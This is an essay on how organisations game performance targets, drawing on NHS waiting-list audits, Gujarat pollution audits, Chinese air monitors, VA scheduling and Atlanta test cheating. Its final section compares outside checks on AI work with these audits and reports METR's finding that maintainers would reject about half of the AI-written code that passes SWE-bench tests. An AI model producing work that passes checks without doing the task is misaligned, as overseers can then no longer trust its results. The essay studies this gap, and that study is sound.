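In February 2025 the United States ended its funding for the Demographic and Health Surveys as it dismantled its foreign aid agency. Surveys stopped at various stages, some during fieldwork. The Gates Foundation, a private charity, later paid to finish some of them. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, supports similar household surveys, but many governments and donors had relied on the American programme for figures they could compare across countries and decades.

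The national school assessment was cut back less. That same month, the US Department of Education cancelled a long-running test of 17-year-olds. In March it dismissed all but a handful of the roughly 100 staff at the statistical agency that runs the assessment. The assessment's governing board then dropped about a dozen tests planned for later years, including some in science and writing. It kept the reading and maths tests that federal law requires, so researchers can still make the comparisons that exposed Kentucky's and Texas's scores, though not in every subject.

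Smaller samples could weaken the check even where the tests continue. If the Kentucky samples had been half as large in both years, the standard error of the change would have been about 3 points instead of 2.1, and the 5.9-point gain would have been barely distinguishable from chance. A missed vaccination survey is hard to make up for later, because families lose cards and mothers forget which doses a child received years before.

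## Audits, journalists and insiders

National surveys rarely show which school or hospital inflated its figures, but an auditor can visit a hospital and compare the figures it reported with its patients' files. Some of the staff may already know that the figures are false, and occasionally one of them tells an inspector or a reporter.

Auditors can check whether a hospital's figures are true or whether the target's purpose advanced, and a hospital can pass the first check but fail the second. In 1997 the Labour Party promised to cut the health service's waiting list of 1,160,000 people by 100,000 in its first year of government. By March 1998 the list had grown to 1,297,000. *Space, place and (waiting) time*, a history of waiting in the health service, explains that the improvement recorded afterwards was misleading because patients were waiting longer for their first hospital appointment,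 a wait that nobody monitored. Patients joined the list only after that appointment. An auditor could have found every entry on the list correct even though patients were waiting as long as before for treatment.

At Stafford Hospital in England, rising death rates drew attention to poor care between 2005 and 2009. Managers were pursuing performance targets to win more independence from the government. *An Evaluation of Alternatives for Providing Care to Veterans* cites an estimate of up to 1,200 extra deaths, though any such estimate depends heavily on the number of deaths expected among similar patients. Checking the hospital's waiting times against its files would not have revealed those deaths.

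Governments mostly commission audits of figures, because the records needed to check them already exist. Some inquiries do less than that. For example, the inspector general in Washington, D.C., examined the police department's controls but did not test its past crime figures.

### The English waiting-list audits

In July 2001 the National Audit Office listed six hospital trusts that had improperly altered their waiting lists. Its *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists* added three more in December. According to Bevan and Hood, the nine trusts had altered nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed an established but incorrect procedure, and in others someone seems to have manipulated the figures deliberately. Four trusts found the problem themselves, while the other five cases emerged only after outside pressure.

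Some trusts had been altering records for years. According to a minister's answer in Hansard, the parliamentary record (*HC Deb 10 July 2002 vol 388 cc1034-5W*, 2002), Guy's and St Thomas' in London did so for four years, and Salford Royal did so from September 1998 to July 2001. St Bartholomew's and The London began in 1996, about five years before the government published its first star ratings. The ratings therefore did not start the practice, though they may have spread it.

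The National Audit Office wanted the health department to investigate any trust that had suspended more than 10 per cent of its waiting patients and had more than 2 per cent waiting over a year. Thirteen trusts met both conditions. This is an easy way to choose where to look, but it would have missed a trust that had hidden its long waits successfully, because few of its patients would have been on record as waiting over a year.

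Ministers then asked the Audit Commission to check the figures hospital by hospital, as Hansard's *HC Deb 06 March 2002 vol 381 c423W* (2002) records. Auditors visited the first 41 trusts between June and November 2002. BBC News' *Hospitals 'fiddled' waiting list figures* (2003) reported deliberate misreporting at three trusts and errors at 19 others, which matches the total of 22 in The Independent's *Waiting list figures fixed in bid to hit NHS targets*. The auditors found errors in 30 per cent of the waiting-list indicators they examined. Weak recording systems made mistakes more likely at 93 per cent of the trusts, and one trust's computers were too poor to provide the information the auditors needed.

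Staff who manipulated the waiting lists left some patients off them. They also offered patients unsuitable appointments and moved those who could not attend to the bottom of the list. Government guidelines allowed staff to offer appointments at very short notice and then penalise patients in this way, although the Audit Commission doubted that patients would think it reasonable. An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the rules would have had to pass this practice.

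Three trusts out of 41 is 7 per cent, a poor estimate of the national share. According to BBC News, the auditors picked many of the first group because of existing concerns about their figures, so the national share may have been lower. It may also have been higher, if some of the errors at the other 19 trusts were deliberate but nobody could prove it. Even if the 41 had been a random sample, the national share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent.

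The direction of the errors would help separate carelessness from gaming. Honest mistakes should make waits look too long about as often as too short. For example, chance alone would lead 18 or more of the 22 trusts to make mistakes in their own favour only about twice in 1,000 times, so a result like that would be evidence of gaming across the group, even if no auditor could show who had done it at any particular trust.

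As a result of the audits, South Manchester lost its only star, and two of the four people involved there resigned from the health service. The other two kept their jobs. A parliamentary committee counted at least ten hospitals with altered lists and found that arrangements for identifying and disciplining those responsible fell well short of good practice. Some of the problems auditors found in 2002 arose after the 2001 report had warned trusts to report accurately, so exposing nine trusts had not been enough to deter the others.

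The Audit Commission planned to spot-check every trust over five years. But the National Audit Office later examined the health service's 18-week limit on waits for planned treatment and again found errors in the recorded times and inconsistencies in how trusts measured them. Digital Health's *Trusts 'mis-recording' data* describes two other cases from this period. Barnet and Chase Farm hospitals had failed to monitor more than 2,000 people on their waiting list, 651 of whom had waited between 18 weeks and a year. At Colchester, whistleblowers told the regulator that staff were under pressure to alter waiting times for cancer patients, and the police opened a criminal investigation.

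### Who pays the auditor

Auditors may have their own reasons to approve a false figure. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. Under the original rules, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

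Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($510) on average for an audit. A thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator already had safeguards against this. It had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

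Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to a modified audit scheme for 2009 and 2010. The rest continued to hire their own auditors. In the modified scheme, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about six days later.

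In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The regulator saw the repeat readings only in aggregate, so it could not use them directly against individual factories.

The researchers also had some of the ordinary audits repeated. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) reports that an ordinary audit was 29 percentage points more likely than a repeat reading to show that a factory met the legal limit for a pollutant. The modified scheme cut this difference by 23 points, or about 80 per cent.

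The false readings clustered just under the limit, as England's altered ambulance times had. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, 73 per cent of ordinary audit readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19 per cent of the repeat readings did. In the modified scheme the figures were 39 and 14 per cent, so some false reporting remained.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both schemes at once, and they reported more truthfully at factories in the modified scheme. Recruiting more honest auditors therefore does not fully explain the improvement. Bevan and Hood's "honest triers" and "reactive gamers" may in some cases be the same people, behaving differently depending on who pays them.

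### Why honest audits reduced pollution

The repeat readings had checked the audit figures. About six months after the final audits, survey teams measured pollution at both groups of factories to check whether it had fallen. University of Chicago Urban Labs' *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports an average reduction of 0.21 standard deviations under the modified scheme, with the cuts coming from the dirtiest factories.

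Duflo and colleagues explain the reduction with a model in which a factory can clean up, pay a fine or buy a false report. The extra amount that it must pay an auditor for a false report, compared with an honest one, is:

price = pV − L

A false report has an expected cost to the auditor of pV − L, where p is the chance that somebody detects it, V is the future business the auditor would then lose, and L is the extra business that a reputation for leniency brings. Suppose V is 200,000 rupees and L is 20,000. If p is 5 per cent, the expected cost is 10,000 − 20,000, or −10,000 rupees, so a false report is cheaper for the auditor than an honest one. If p rises to 20 per cent, the false report costs 20,000 rupees more than an honest one.

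A factory facing a fine of 15,000 rupees would then do better to have an honest audit. It would clean up if that cost less than 15,000 rupees, and otherwise pay the fine. Honest audits therefore reduce pollution only if the regulator punishes it. Gujarat's regulator did so often enough to matter. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about 10 per cent of the factories. It was most likely to penalise the dirtiest factories, which may be why they reduced their pollution the most.

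Because the researchers chose the factories at random, their study gives better evidence than the studies of England's hospitals that truthful figures cause improvement. It does not show which of the changes mattered most. False reporting fell further when pay for accuracy began in the second year, but the researchers had not randomised that change separately. They also warn that the results may not apply in other countries or industries.

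The same project roughly doubled government inspections at a random half of a larger group of factories, from two a year to four. Inspectors cited these factories for more violations, but the estimated fall in pollution was only about 0.1 standard deviations. That could have been chance, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit. In a preliminary analysis of the inspections, Duflo and colleagues suggest that an inspection was still several steps from a penalty.

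3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator followed the advice to assign auditors at random and pay them a predetermined fee. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, had helped pay for the study.

### Automatic monitors in China

In China, city officials reported local air pollution to a central government that wanted it reduced. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), an automatic monitoring programme that began in 2014 revealed how much the officials had underreported pollution.

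*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) makes 654 comparisons of reported pollution shortly before and after a city switched to automatic monitoring. The switch happened on different days in different cities. Starting an automatic monitor does not make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in the reported level should come from the change in reporting. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher.

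If the automatic readings were correct, officials had been reporting a true level of 135 as 100, which hid about a quarter of the pollution. A new instrument can also give higher readings for purely technical reasons. But Greenstone and colleagues reported in a 2020 working paper that the underreporting was greater in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. A technical difference between instruments would not obviously be larger in poorer cities.

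After automation, residents responded to the new figures by searching online more often for face masks and air filters, and such searches strongly predict purchases. People had apparently been protecting themselves too little because they believed the air was cleaner than it was. Better protection is a benefit of accurate data even if no official changes a policy, but the increase in searches is not evidence that the air improved.

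Automation stops people from altering a number between the instrument and the report, but they can still interfere with the instrument. A Chinese court convicted environmental officials in Xi'an who had blocked the air intakes of monitors with cotton gauze.

### Charts and appointment dates at the veterans' health service

The health service for US military veterans hired an outside contractor to measure its quality of care. The contractor's reviewers read samples of patients' records and noted, for example, whether people with diabetes had received the recommended tests. But the service measured waiting times from dates that its own schedulers entered.

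The waiting time was the number of days between the date the patient wanted to be seen and the date of the appointment. If a veteran asked on 1 March for the earliest possible visit and the first free appointment was on 20 May, the wait was 80 days. If the scheduler instead entered 20 May as the date the veteran wanted, the recorded wait was zero. In 2012 congressional auditors warned that the waiting times were unreliable, but the manipulation continued.

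In 2014 a whistleblower reported that at least 40 veterans had died while waiting for care from the Phoenix branch, which had allegedly put more than 1,400 people on a secret list to hide the delays. According to *An Evaluation of Alternatives for Providing Care to Veterans*, the service's inspector general confirmed that the unofficial list existed and found 28 cases of clinically significant delay. Six of these were associated with deaths, but the inspector general did not conclude that the delays had caused them. By August 2014 the inspector general was investigating 93 facilities and had confirmed that manipulation of waiting times was widespread.

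The outside reviewers had no appointment targets to meet, but they were not fully independent. The health service paid their employer, and the service's own doctors and nurses wrote the records they read. If a doctor recorded advice about smoking that the patient never received, the reviewer would count it as given. A blood test is harder to invent because the laboratory has its own record of it. The reviews also could not reveal the harm in Phoenix, because a veteran still waiting for a first appointment had no treatment record to sample.

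Outside review may not be the reason the quality measures seemed more reliable than the waiting times, because the waiting-time target was also harder to meet. Demand for appointments probably exceeded what the service could supply, whereas a clinic could often raise its rate of routine tests by reminding doctors to order them. Staff therefore had more reason to falsify waiting times, whoever recorded them. Also, nobody investigated the quality measures as intensively as the waiting times after Phoenix, so some misreporting there could have gone unnoticed.

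### How a newspaper found the Atlanta cheating

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the city's daily newspaper, found signs of cheating in test scores that the state itself had published. In 2008 and 2009 its reporters looked for schools whose scores had changed by an implausible amount. One can express how unusual a school's score is as:

z = (A − P) ÷ s

A is the school's actual average, P is the average predicted from its earlier results, and s is the typical size of the prediction error. If a school's predicted average is 810 points, its typical error is 7, and its pupils average 845, then z is (845 − 810) / 7 = 5. If the errors are normally distributed, a score at least that far above the prediction should occur by chance about three times in ten million.

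A reporter who checks every school, year group and subject in a state might make 10,000 comparisons. About 13 of them would have a z-score above 3 by chance alone, so it would be unfair to accuse every such school of cheating. Chance would be very unlikely to produce a z-score of 5 even across that many comparisons, but an excellent new teacher or a change in which pupils attend the school can also produce a large gain. The scores gave good reason to investigate but could not prove that anyone had cheated.

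Better evidence came from the answer sheets, which the state scanned to count answers that had been erased and changed from wrong to right. One pupil may correct many answers, but a whole class is unlikely to make far more such corrections than other classes. Georgia's governor was dissatisfied with the school district's own inquiry and in 2010 appointed special investigators who could compel testimony. Their July 2011 report confirmed the cheating at 44 schools that Holmström recounts.

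Many teachers confessed to the investigators. Some had known about the cheating for years, but the investigators described a culture of fear in which staff who complained risked retaliation. The newspaper could start its work without these people because the cheating had produced sudden gains in public data. Reporters would not have found such a gain at a school that added the same few points to its results every year.

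The investigation was also slow, and its report came two years after the 2009 test. In that time teachers could not rely on the scores to identify which children needed help with reading or maths, and some of those children had moved on to other schools.

### Why exposure is an unreliable check

Leaks and newspaper investigations work partly because managers cannot know when they will come, whereas English hospitals could prepare for a week of measurement. Bevan and Hood note that even in the Soviet Union, public criticism of managers in the media helped to limit gaming.

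Publicly known cases are a poor guide to how common gaming is. If outsiders and internal checks expose half of all trusts that alter their lists, nine known cases imply 18 in total, but if they expose one in ten, the total is 90. A year without scandals could likewise mean that gaming has stopped or that nobody has reported it.

Reporters are also more likely to pursue a story with identifiable victims. The Phoenix allegations were hard to ignore because they involved veterans who had died while waiting and who had families. People harmed by a false pollution reading in Gujarat had no way to connect an illness to a particular factory. If a clinic wrongly counts a child as vaccinated, the child may never fall ill, and the parents of a child who does are unlikely to know about the false count.

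Early reports can also be wrong about the scale of the harm. The first claim about Phoenix was that at least 40 people had died, while the inspector general linked six deaths to significant delays. The two numbers do not measure quite the same thing, and six deaths were serious enough, but an overseer who relied only on the first claim could have misjudged the problem. Where the government controls the press, newspapers may spread false figures instead of exposing them, as China's did with harvests during the Great Leap Forward.

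Insiders need protection because employers can punish them for speaking out. After the waiting-list cases, the National Audit Office recommended that the health department strengthen its instructions against confidentiality clauses in settlements with departing staff. It also wanted health service employers to share job applicants' full employment histories, so that a manager who had altered lists could not move to another hospital without its knowledge. It said that external, independent teams should investigate alleged irregularities.

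Inspectors who visit in person make it easier for staff to come forward. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors get a useful tip-off from staff on nearly every visit. In 2005, by contrast, England's health service was moving to an assessment system that relied more on self-assessment and existing data than on site visits. Responsibility for auditing data quality was also passing from the Audit Commission to a regulator that had no staff based in hospitals.

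## Whether outside data caused the successes

Premise 4 of the argument is that outside evidence helped to produce the real improvement that came with some gamed targets. Outside evidence exists for each success described so far, but this supports the premise less than it seems to, because nobody could have recognised the successes without that evidence.

Suppose governments set 100 targets, organisations game all of them, and 40 bring real improvement anyway. Outside data exist for half of the targets, chosen at random, and have no effect on anyone's behaviour. Researchers could confirm only the successes with outside data, about 20. The other 20 or so would look just like failures without outside data, because the only evidence in either case would be a good report from people who had a reason to produce one. Every confirmed success would therefore have outside data, even though the data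 caused none of them.

A proper test of premise 4 would compare how often targets work with and without outside data, but researchers need outside data to tell whether a target worked. One way around this is to ask when people used the data. Researchers can often establish years later whether an improvement was real, even if nobody acted on outside data while the target was in force.

| | Real improvement | Little or no real improvement |
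|---|---|---|
| **Outside data used in time** | Pollution from Gujarat's factories under the modified audits | No good case; the extra factory inspections in Gujarat come closest |
| **Outside data not used in time** | English waiting lists; the four-hour emergency limit | Care at Stafford Hospital; China's grain harvests in the Great Leap Forward |

The Gujarat audits are the best causal evidence for premise 4, because researchers chose the factories at random. The waiting lists and the four-hour limit are the best evidence against it, because the death records that confirmed those successes came too late to cause them.

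The number of cases in each cell is no guide to how often each combination occurs, because researchers choose to study targets with good records and journalists choose scandals. But a single sound case of real improvement without timely outside data is enough to show that targets can work without such data.

### The audit hole

English overseers had some outside evidence, so it matters how much of it they used. Central monitoring units did check whether hospitals' returns were complete and consistent, despite the "audit hole" that Bevan and Hood describe. Such a check can find missing or contradictory entries, but not a false entry that agrees with the rest.

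Ministers also lacked outcome data they had promised to provide. After the scandal over children's heart surgery at Bristol, they promised that from 2004 they would publish death rates adjusted for patients' risk, but they failed to do so because the detailed data were hard to collect.

The waiting-list audits and patient surveys partly made up for the lack of outside data, and some managers may have behaved better because they feared the next audit. The English case therefore shows improvement with few outside checks, but we can't tell from it what would have happened with none.

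### Four health services compared

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also had death registers but did not adopt England's star ratings or sanctions. By the end of March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for admission. Bevan and Hood report that the equivalent shares of waiting patients were 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

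Scotland started with the stricter limit in 2000, a maximum wait of 12 months with some exceptions, while England still allowed 18. But Scotland did not publish waiting times for each hospital or threaten managers who missed the limit.

These are official figures, and gaming may have made England's look better than they should. Scotland's published figures also left out many patients who were waiting. Propper and colleagues used admission records, so their finding that English waits fell relative to Scotland's is more reliable.

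Propper and colleagues also checked whether hospitals had met the target by treating long-waiting patients before urgent ones. The share of urgent patients admitted within 14 days fell in England relative to Scotland, but the two countries had begun to diverge before the policy, so the comparison cannot show that the target caused the fall. Within England, hospitals under more pressure from the target were no slower to admit urgent patients.

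Those English hospitals all had the same register of deaths and the same national auditors, yet a hospital at the 90th percentile of pressure admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one at the 10th percentile. The threat of sanctions for missing the target can explain this difference, but outside data cannot, because they were available for every hospital.

Bevan and Hamblin (2009) found a similar pattern in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. All four countries adopted the eight-minute target, though with different deadlines. England met it on average from 2003, while the other three reached fewer than 60 per cent of calls within eight minutes. Wales had the same 2001 deadline as England but, after missing it, lowered the requirement from 75 per cent of calls to 65 in 2004 and 60 in 2005. Lack of money does not explain its results, since the Welsh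 service spent more per person than rural services in England.

The English services improved most where the ratings put pressure on them. Three of 32 met the eight-minute target for life-threatening calls in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. The ratings set no eight-minute target for less serious calls, and in both years only one service reached 75 per cent of those within eight minutes. Inspectors estimated that the most dramatic alterations to recorded times had raised a service's result by at most 6 per cent, while services' results had improved by up to 20 per cent.

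That estimate covers only altered times. Services also decided for themselves which calls counted as life-threatening, and Bevan and Hamblin consider this more serious. A faster response also doesn't prove that more patients survived. The government had claimed that meeting the target could save up to 1,800 lives a year, but the star ratings included no measure of survival. Bevan and Hamblin suggest counting how many patients' hearts restart after a cardiac arrest, because a rise in reported speed without a rise in that number would be suspicious. In 2011 the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* concluded that using the eight-minute target without more direct measures of patient outcomes had skewed how services managed their work.

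### Which sanctions mattered

The star ratings combined publicity with threats to managers' jobs. In 2001 the health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Bevan and Hamblin think damage to reputations was an important cause of the improvement, but say further research is needed to separate its effect from that of the threat of dismissal.

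Bevan had an interest in the answer because he had been a director of the inspectorate that helped develop the ratings, according to *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a 2014 London School of Economics account of his research. The same account reports that Scotland later matched England's performance by strengthening accountability for its own targets. We would expect this if sanctions caused the successes, though stricter accountability may also have brought better monitoring.

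Australia provides some independent support. *New Zealand's emergency department target* attributes differences in the effect of Australia's four-hour emergency target to how much each state government emphasized it. In New Zealand, where the pressure was informal, almost every district reached or nearly reached the country's own target by 2012.

### Outcome data with and without publicity

Bevan and Hamblin describe a Wisconsin experiment that offers another way to separate the effect of data from the effect of pressure. It used a report that ranked 24 hospitals by deaths and complications. One set of hospitals had its results publicised in newspapers, in libraries and online. Managers in a second set received their results privately, and a third set received no report.

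The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. Their managers acted because they were worried about their hospitals' reputations. They did not expect to lose patients, and later analysis found no shift of patients away from low-ranked hospitals. Managers who received private reports also had outcome data, so the data alone evidently did little to prompt improvement.

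New York State has published death rates after heart bypass surgery since 1989, adjusted for how ill the patients were. By 1992 it had the lowest adjusted death rate of any state. Almost all the hospitals that used the data to improve were ones the state had named as having unusually high death rates. However, one study found that such reports gave surgeons a reason to turn away difficult cases, so some of the improvement may not have been real.

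Scotland published comparisons of hospital outcomes from 1984 but deliberately avoided ranking hospitals or damaging their reputations. Two evaluations found that hospital staff rarely used the reports. Poor data and weak adjustment for patients' illnesses made the reports less credible, so the lack of publicity may not be the only reason staff rarely used them.

England had a similar experience with its first national public health targets, set in 1992. Many of these were for death rates, which local health authorities could not easily manipulate. *Learning From the European Experience of Using Targets to Improve Population Health* cites an independent evaluation that judged the targets' effect on local policy negligible by 1997. The authorities had given priority to waiting times and budgets.

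### Why a manager might improve the work

Sanctions explain why managers responded to a target, but not why they improved the work instead of only gaming the figure. A manager about to miss a target has three options, each with a cost:

improve the work: e

game the figure: m + pF

miss the target: T

Here e is the effort of real improvement, m is the trouble and guilt of gaming, p is the chance of exposure, F is the penalty for exposure, and T is the penalty for missing the target. The manager chooses the least burdensome option.

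Suppose the manager loses 3 by improving the work (e), 5 by gaming the target (m) and 10 by missing it (T). The manager improves the work even with no chance of exposure. Once the easy improvements are used up and e rises to 7, the manager games the target instead, because m is still 5. A 10 per cent chance of exposure with a penalty of 40 would add 4 to the expected loss from gaming, bringing it to 9, and the manager would again improve the work. If T were only 2, the manager would miss the target in all of these cases.

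Outside data matter in this model by raising p. Several other explanations for the English successes work through e or m instead.

If hospitals and ambulance services had been badly organised, real improvement may have been easy. London's ambulance service raised its result from 40 to 75.1 per cent under a plan to improve the service, and Essex bought new vehicles and changed how it supplied crews. If this explanation is right, we should see large early gains and more gaming later, whether or not anyone checks the figures. New Zealand's emergency departments followed that pattern. If outside data were the cause, hospitals facing more checks should have improved more than others that began with similar waits.

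**Professional ethics.** Doctors and nurses may find falsifying a record distasteful, which would make m high. Ethics alone cannot explain why England improved more than its neighbours, unless English staff were more conscientious than Scottish or Welsh staff. But ethics could explain why many English staff responded to pressure by doing real work. Testing this would require comparing hospitals with the same sanctions and checks but different staff attitudes. New Zealand's Hospital 3, where some staff refused to falsify times, does not provide that comparison because its managers also applied less pressure.

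Hamblin later took a less favourable view of targets than the ambulance study might suggest. In *Beyond Targets*, Hamblin and Shuker (2020) argue that enthusiasm for tight targets reflects distrust of professionals and may have made it worse. They propose that patients, local providers and central agencies agree on how to pursue national goals. If they are right, pressure could gradually lower m by weakening the ethics that had restrained gaming.

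A target may succeed because it is close to its purpose. Patients want shorter waits, so a hospital that really shortens them has done much of what the target was for. LSE gives waiting times, ambulance response times and school league tables as examples of targets that can work, and policing as an area where targets can make performance worse. The distinction is reasonable, but services gamed all three of the targets it says can work. Kentucky is a better test because the same outside assessment covered reading and maths. Only maths improved on it, so the existence of the assessment alone cannot explain the difference. The maths target may have been closer to its purpose, or maths may simply have been easier to improve.

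Staff may have gamed too little to cancel the real gains. Kelman and Friedman found no side effects from the four-hour limit, which is consistent with this explanation. But according to *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments*, a purely statistical study of this kind probably could not detect gaming, because hospitals game in different ways and the effects may disappear in a national average.

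Staff could have gamed so little because they feared exposure. If so, gaming should fall after a visible exposure and rise when checks stop. The ambulance services provide some evidence against this. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders in 2003, yet between April 2005 and July 2006 its control room changed the response times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls. In 2006 an audit prompted by whistleblowers found inaccurate records at six of 31 services. Exposure evidently did not deter everyone, perhaps because punishment seemed more certain for missing the target than for gaming it.

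### Death rates at Stafford Hospital

At Stafford Hospital, overseers had outside data in time to act but explained them away. In April 2007 Dr Foster Intelligence, a company that compared hospitals, published a high death rate for the trust that ran the hospital. It reported 878 deaths in 2005–06, compared with about 699 expected for similar patients based on the national pattern.

The trust blamed errors in staff's recording of diagnoses. The regional health authority commissioned university researchers to examine the method behind the figures. The authority also obtained death rates for individual diagnoses but did not use them to look for poor care of particular groups of patients. The researchers criticised the method in June 2008, three months after the national inspectorate had announced an investigation of the trust.

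The trust's explanation had some basis. Deaths are hard to falsify, but the expected number depended on diagnoses entered by the hospital's own staff, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths was only partly independent of the hospital. Burton and George Eliot hospitals, in the same region, had even higher ratios that year. Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* argues that the widely quoted figure of 400 to 1,200 deaths is of very little use for understanding what happened at the trust.

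A doubtful death rate could still have been a reason to inspect the wards. According to the Health Foundation, the government's response to a public inquiry in 2013 included tougher inspections and a review of the trusts with the highest death rates. Overseers could have done something similar in 2007. The case shows that having outside data is not enough, but we cannot tell from it how many patients a prompt inspection would have helped.

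### The American readmission penalties

In October 2012 Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, began cutting payments to hospitals where unusually many patients were readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The penalties at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A hospital could reduce readmissions by improving care, or by treating returning patients in the emergency department when they needed to be admitted.

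Readmissions fell, but analysts disagreed about whether the policy had harmed patients, even though Medicare had death records that hospitals could not easily alter. In 2018 Rishi Wadhera and colleagues reported that deaths within 30 days of discharge had risen among patients with heart failure and pneumonia, relative to earlier trends. They found no significant rise in deaths within 45 days of admission. The same year, Rohan Khera and colleagues also found that deaths after discharge were rising for those two conditions, but saw no sign that the policy had accelerated the rise.

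The disagreement was largely about what would have happened without the penalties. Suppose a death rate rises from 8.0 to 8.4 per cent in the four years before a policy and reaches 9.0 per cent four years after it. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have reached 8.8 per cent, so the policy appears to have caused 2 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. If an analyst thinks the trend was already steepening and projects 9.0 per cent, the policy appears harmless. An overseer with accurate outside data may therefore still not know whether to change a target.

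### Soviet factories and Chinese harvests

Soviet planners ran a system of production targets for about 60 years. Bevan and Hood, drawing on earlier studies, report that it helped to industrialise a backward economy but suffered from gaming throughout. Planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output, so managers held back production. A wise director, one economist wrote, would fulfil 105 per cent of the plan but never 125 per cent. Factories also neglected quality, which was harder to measure than quantity.

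Criticism in the press was a more useful check than supervisors, who were judged by the same indicators as the managers. Factory managers did not control Soviet newspapers, so exposure was a threat to them even though the papers were not independent of the state. This check could work only while the leadership wanted to hear about the kind of gaming the press reported.

During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials competed to report enormous harvests, and newspapers repeated the false figures. The state took grain from villages based on the officials' reports and left many villages with too little to eat. Most estimates of deaths in the resulting famine lie between 15 and 45 million.

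The economist Amartya Sen argues that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he writes that the Chinese authorities believed they had 100 million more tonnes of grain than they did. A free press could have corrected this error. But Sen's argument also depends on elections and public criticism, which give a government a reason to act on what it learns.

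In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned Mao Zedong in a letter criticising the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed him, and officials then had even more reason to hide bad harvests. Better information might have saved many lives, but only if the leadership had been willing to use it. Amartya Sen also acknowledges that India's free press was much less effective against chronic hunger than against famine.

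### What remains of premise 4

The evidence shows that targets can bring real improvement even when nobody uses outside data in time. Waiting times in England fell despite the gap in auditing, and comparisons between countries and between hospitals suggest that sanctions were the main reason. Extra money, spare capacity and staff who wanted shorter waits probably helped.

The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that outside data can help turn pressure into real improvement when gaming would otherwise be easier and exposure has consequences. Gujarat's audits support this directly, because the regulator was willing to punish polluters. The Wisconsin experiment supports it less fully, because it measured hospitals' efforts to improve and the pressure came from publicity. In the model, outside data should matter most after the easy improvements run out, which is also when years of good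 results may reassure an overseer.

England could have tested how much its audits contributed to shorter waits. The Audit Commission could have scheduled its spot checks in random order and told each trust its date well in advance. Researchers could then have used admission records to see whether waits fell faster at the trusts that expected auditors first.

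## AI work whose results can be observed

A company that uses an AI system to write software can learn how good the work is from people and records outside the system's control. Programmers accept or reject the code, customers use the finished program or ignore it, and the program may later break down. Each kind of evidence has a rough counterpart in public services:

| Evidence about AI work | Counterpart in public services | Main weakness |
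|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, use and failure of software | Death records, later earnings | Results also depend on the people who review and sell the software |
| Users' opinions and complaints | Surveys of patients and crime victims | Users may not know how the work would have gone without AI |
| Re-examination of test results | Audits of waiting lists | Examiners miss cheating that they do not recognise |
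| Reports from people harmed | Journalism and whistleblowers | Victims have to notice the harm and trace its cause |

For the evidence to be independent, the AI system must not be able to influence it. If outsiders want to judge the company that built the system, the company must not be able to influence it either. A developer's internal logs may be good evidence for the developer, but the public sees only what the developer releases from them.

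### Code that passes its tests

AI developers often measure programming ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. The AI system changes the project's code to solve a problem, and automated tests then check the result. In a real project, the maintainers, who are responsible for the code, would also read a proposed change (a "pull request", or PR) before accepting it.

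METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgments. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes by five AI systems, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change.

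The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes, so some rejections reflect differences in taste or strictness. METR allowed for this by dividing the acceptance rate for AI code by 0.68. Suppose an AI system attempts 100 problems, passes the tests on 50, and writes 17 changes that maintainers would accept. The adjusted figure is 17 ÷ 0.68 = 25, half the number that passed. In the actual results, adjusted acceptance averaged about 24 percentage points below the test score, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI code that passes the tests.

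Some of the rejected code worked but was badly written or did not follow the project's standards, problems the tests did not cover. Other changes broke another part of the program or failed to solve the original problem, so their passing test results were wrong.

The AI systems had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. The newest system in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. METR also found that the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was widening, but this result was weak and disappeared when it counted only the systems that had been the best at their release. Maintainers decide whether to accept code before anybody uses it, so their acceptance cannot show whether the program would have failed later.

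### What programmers believe about their speed

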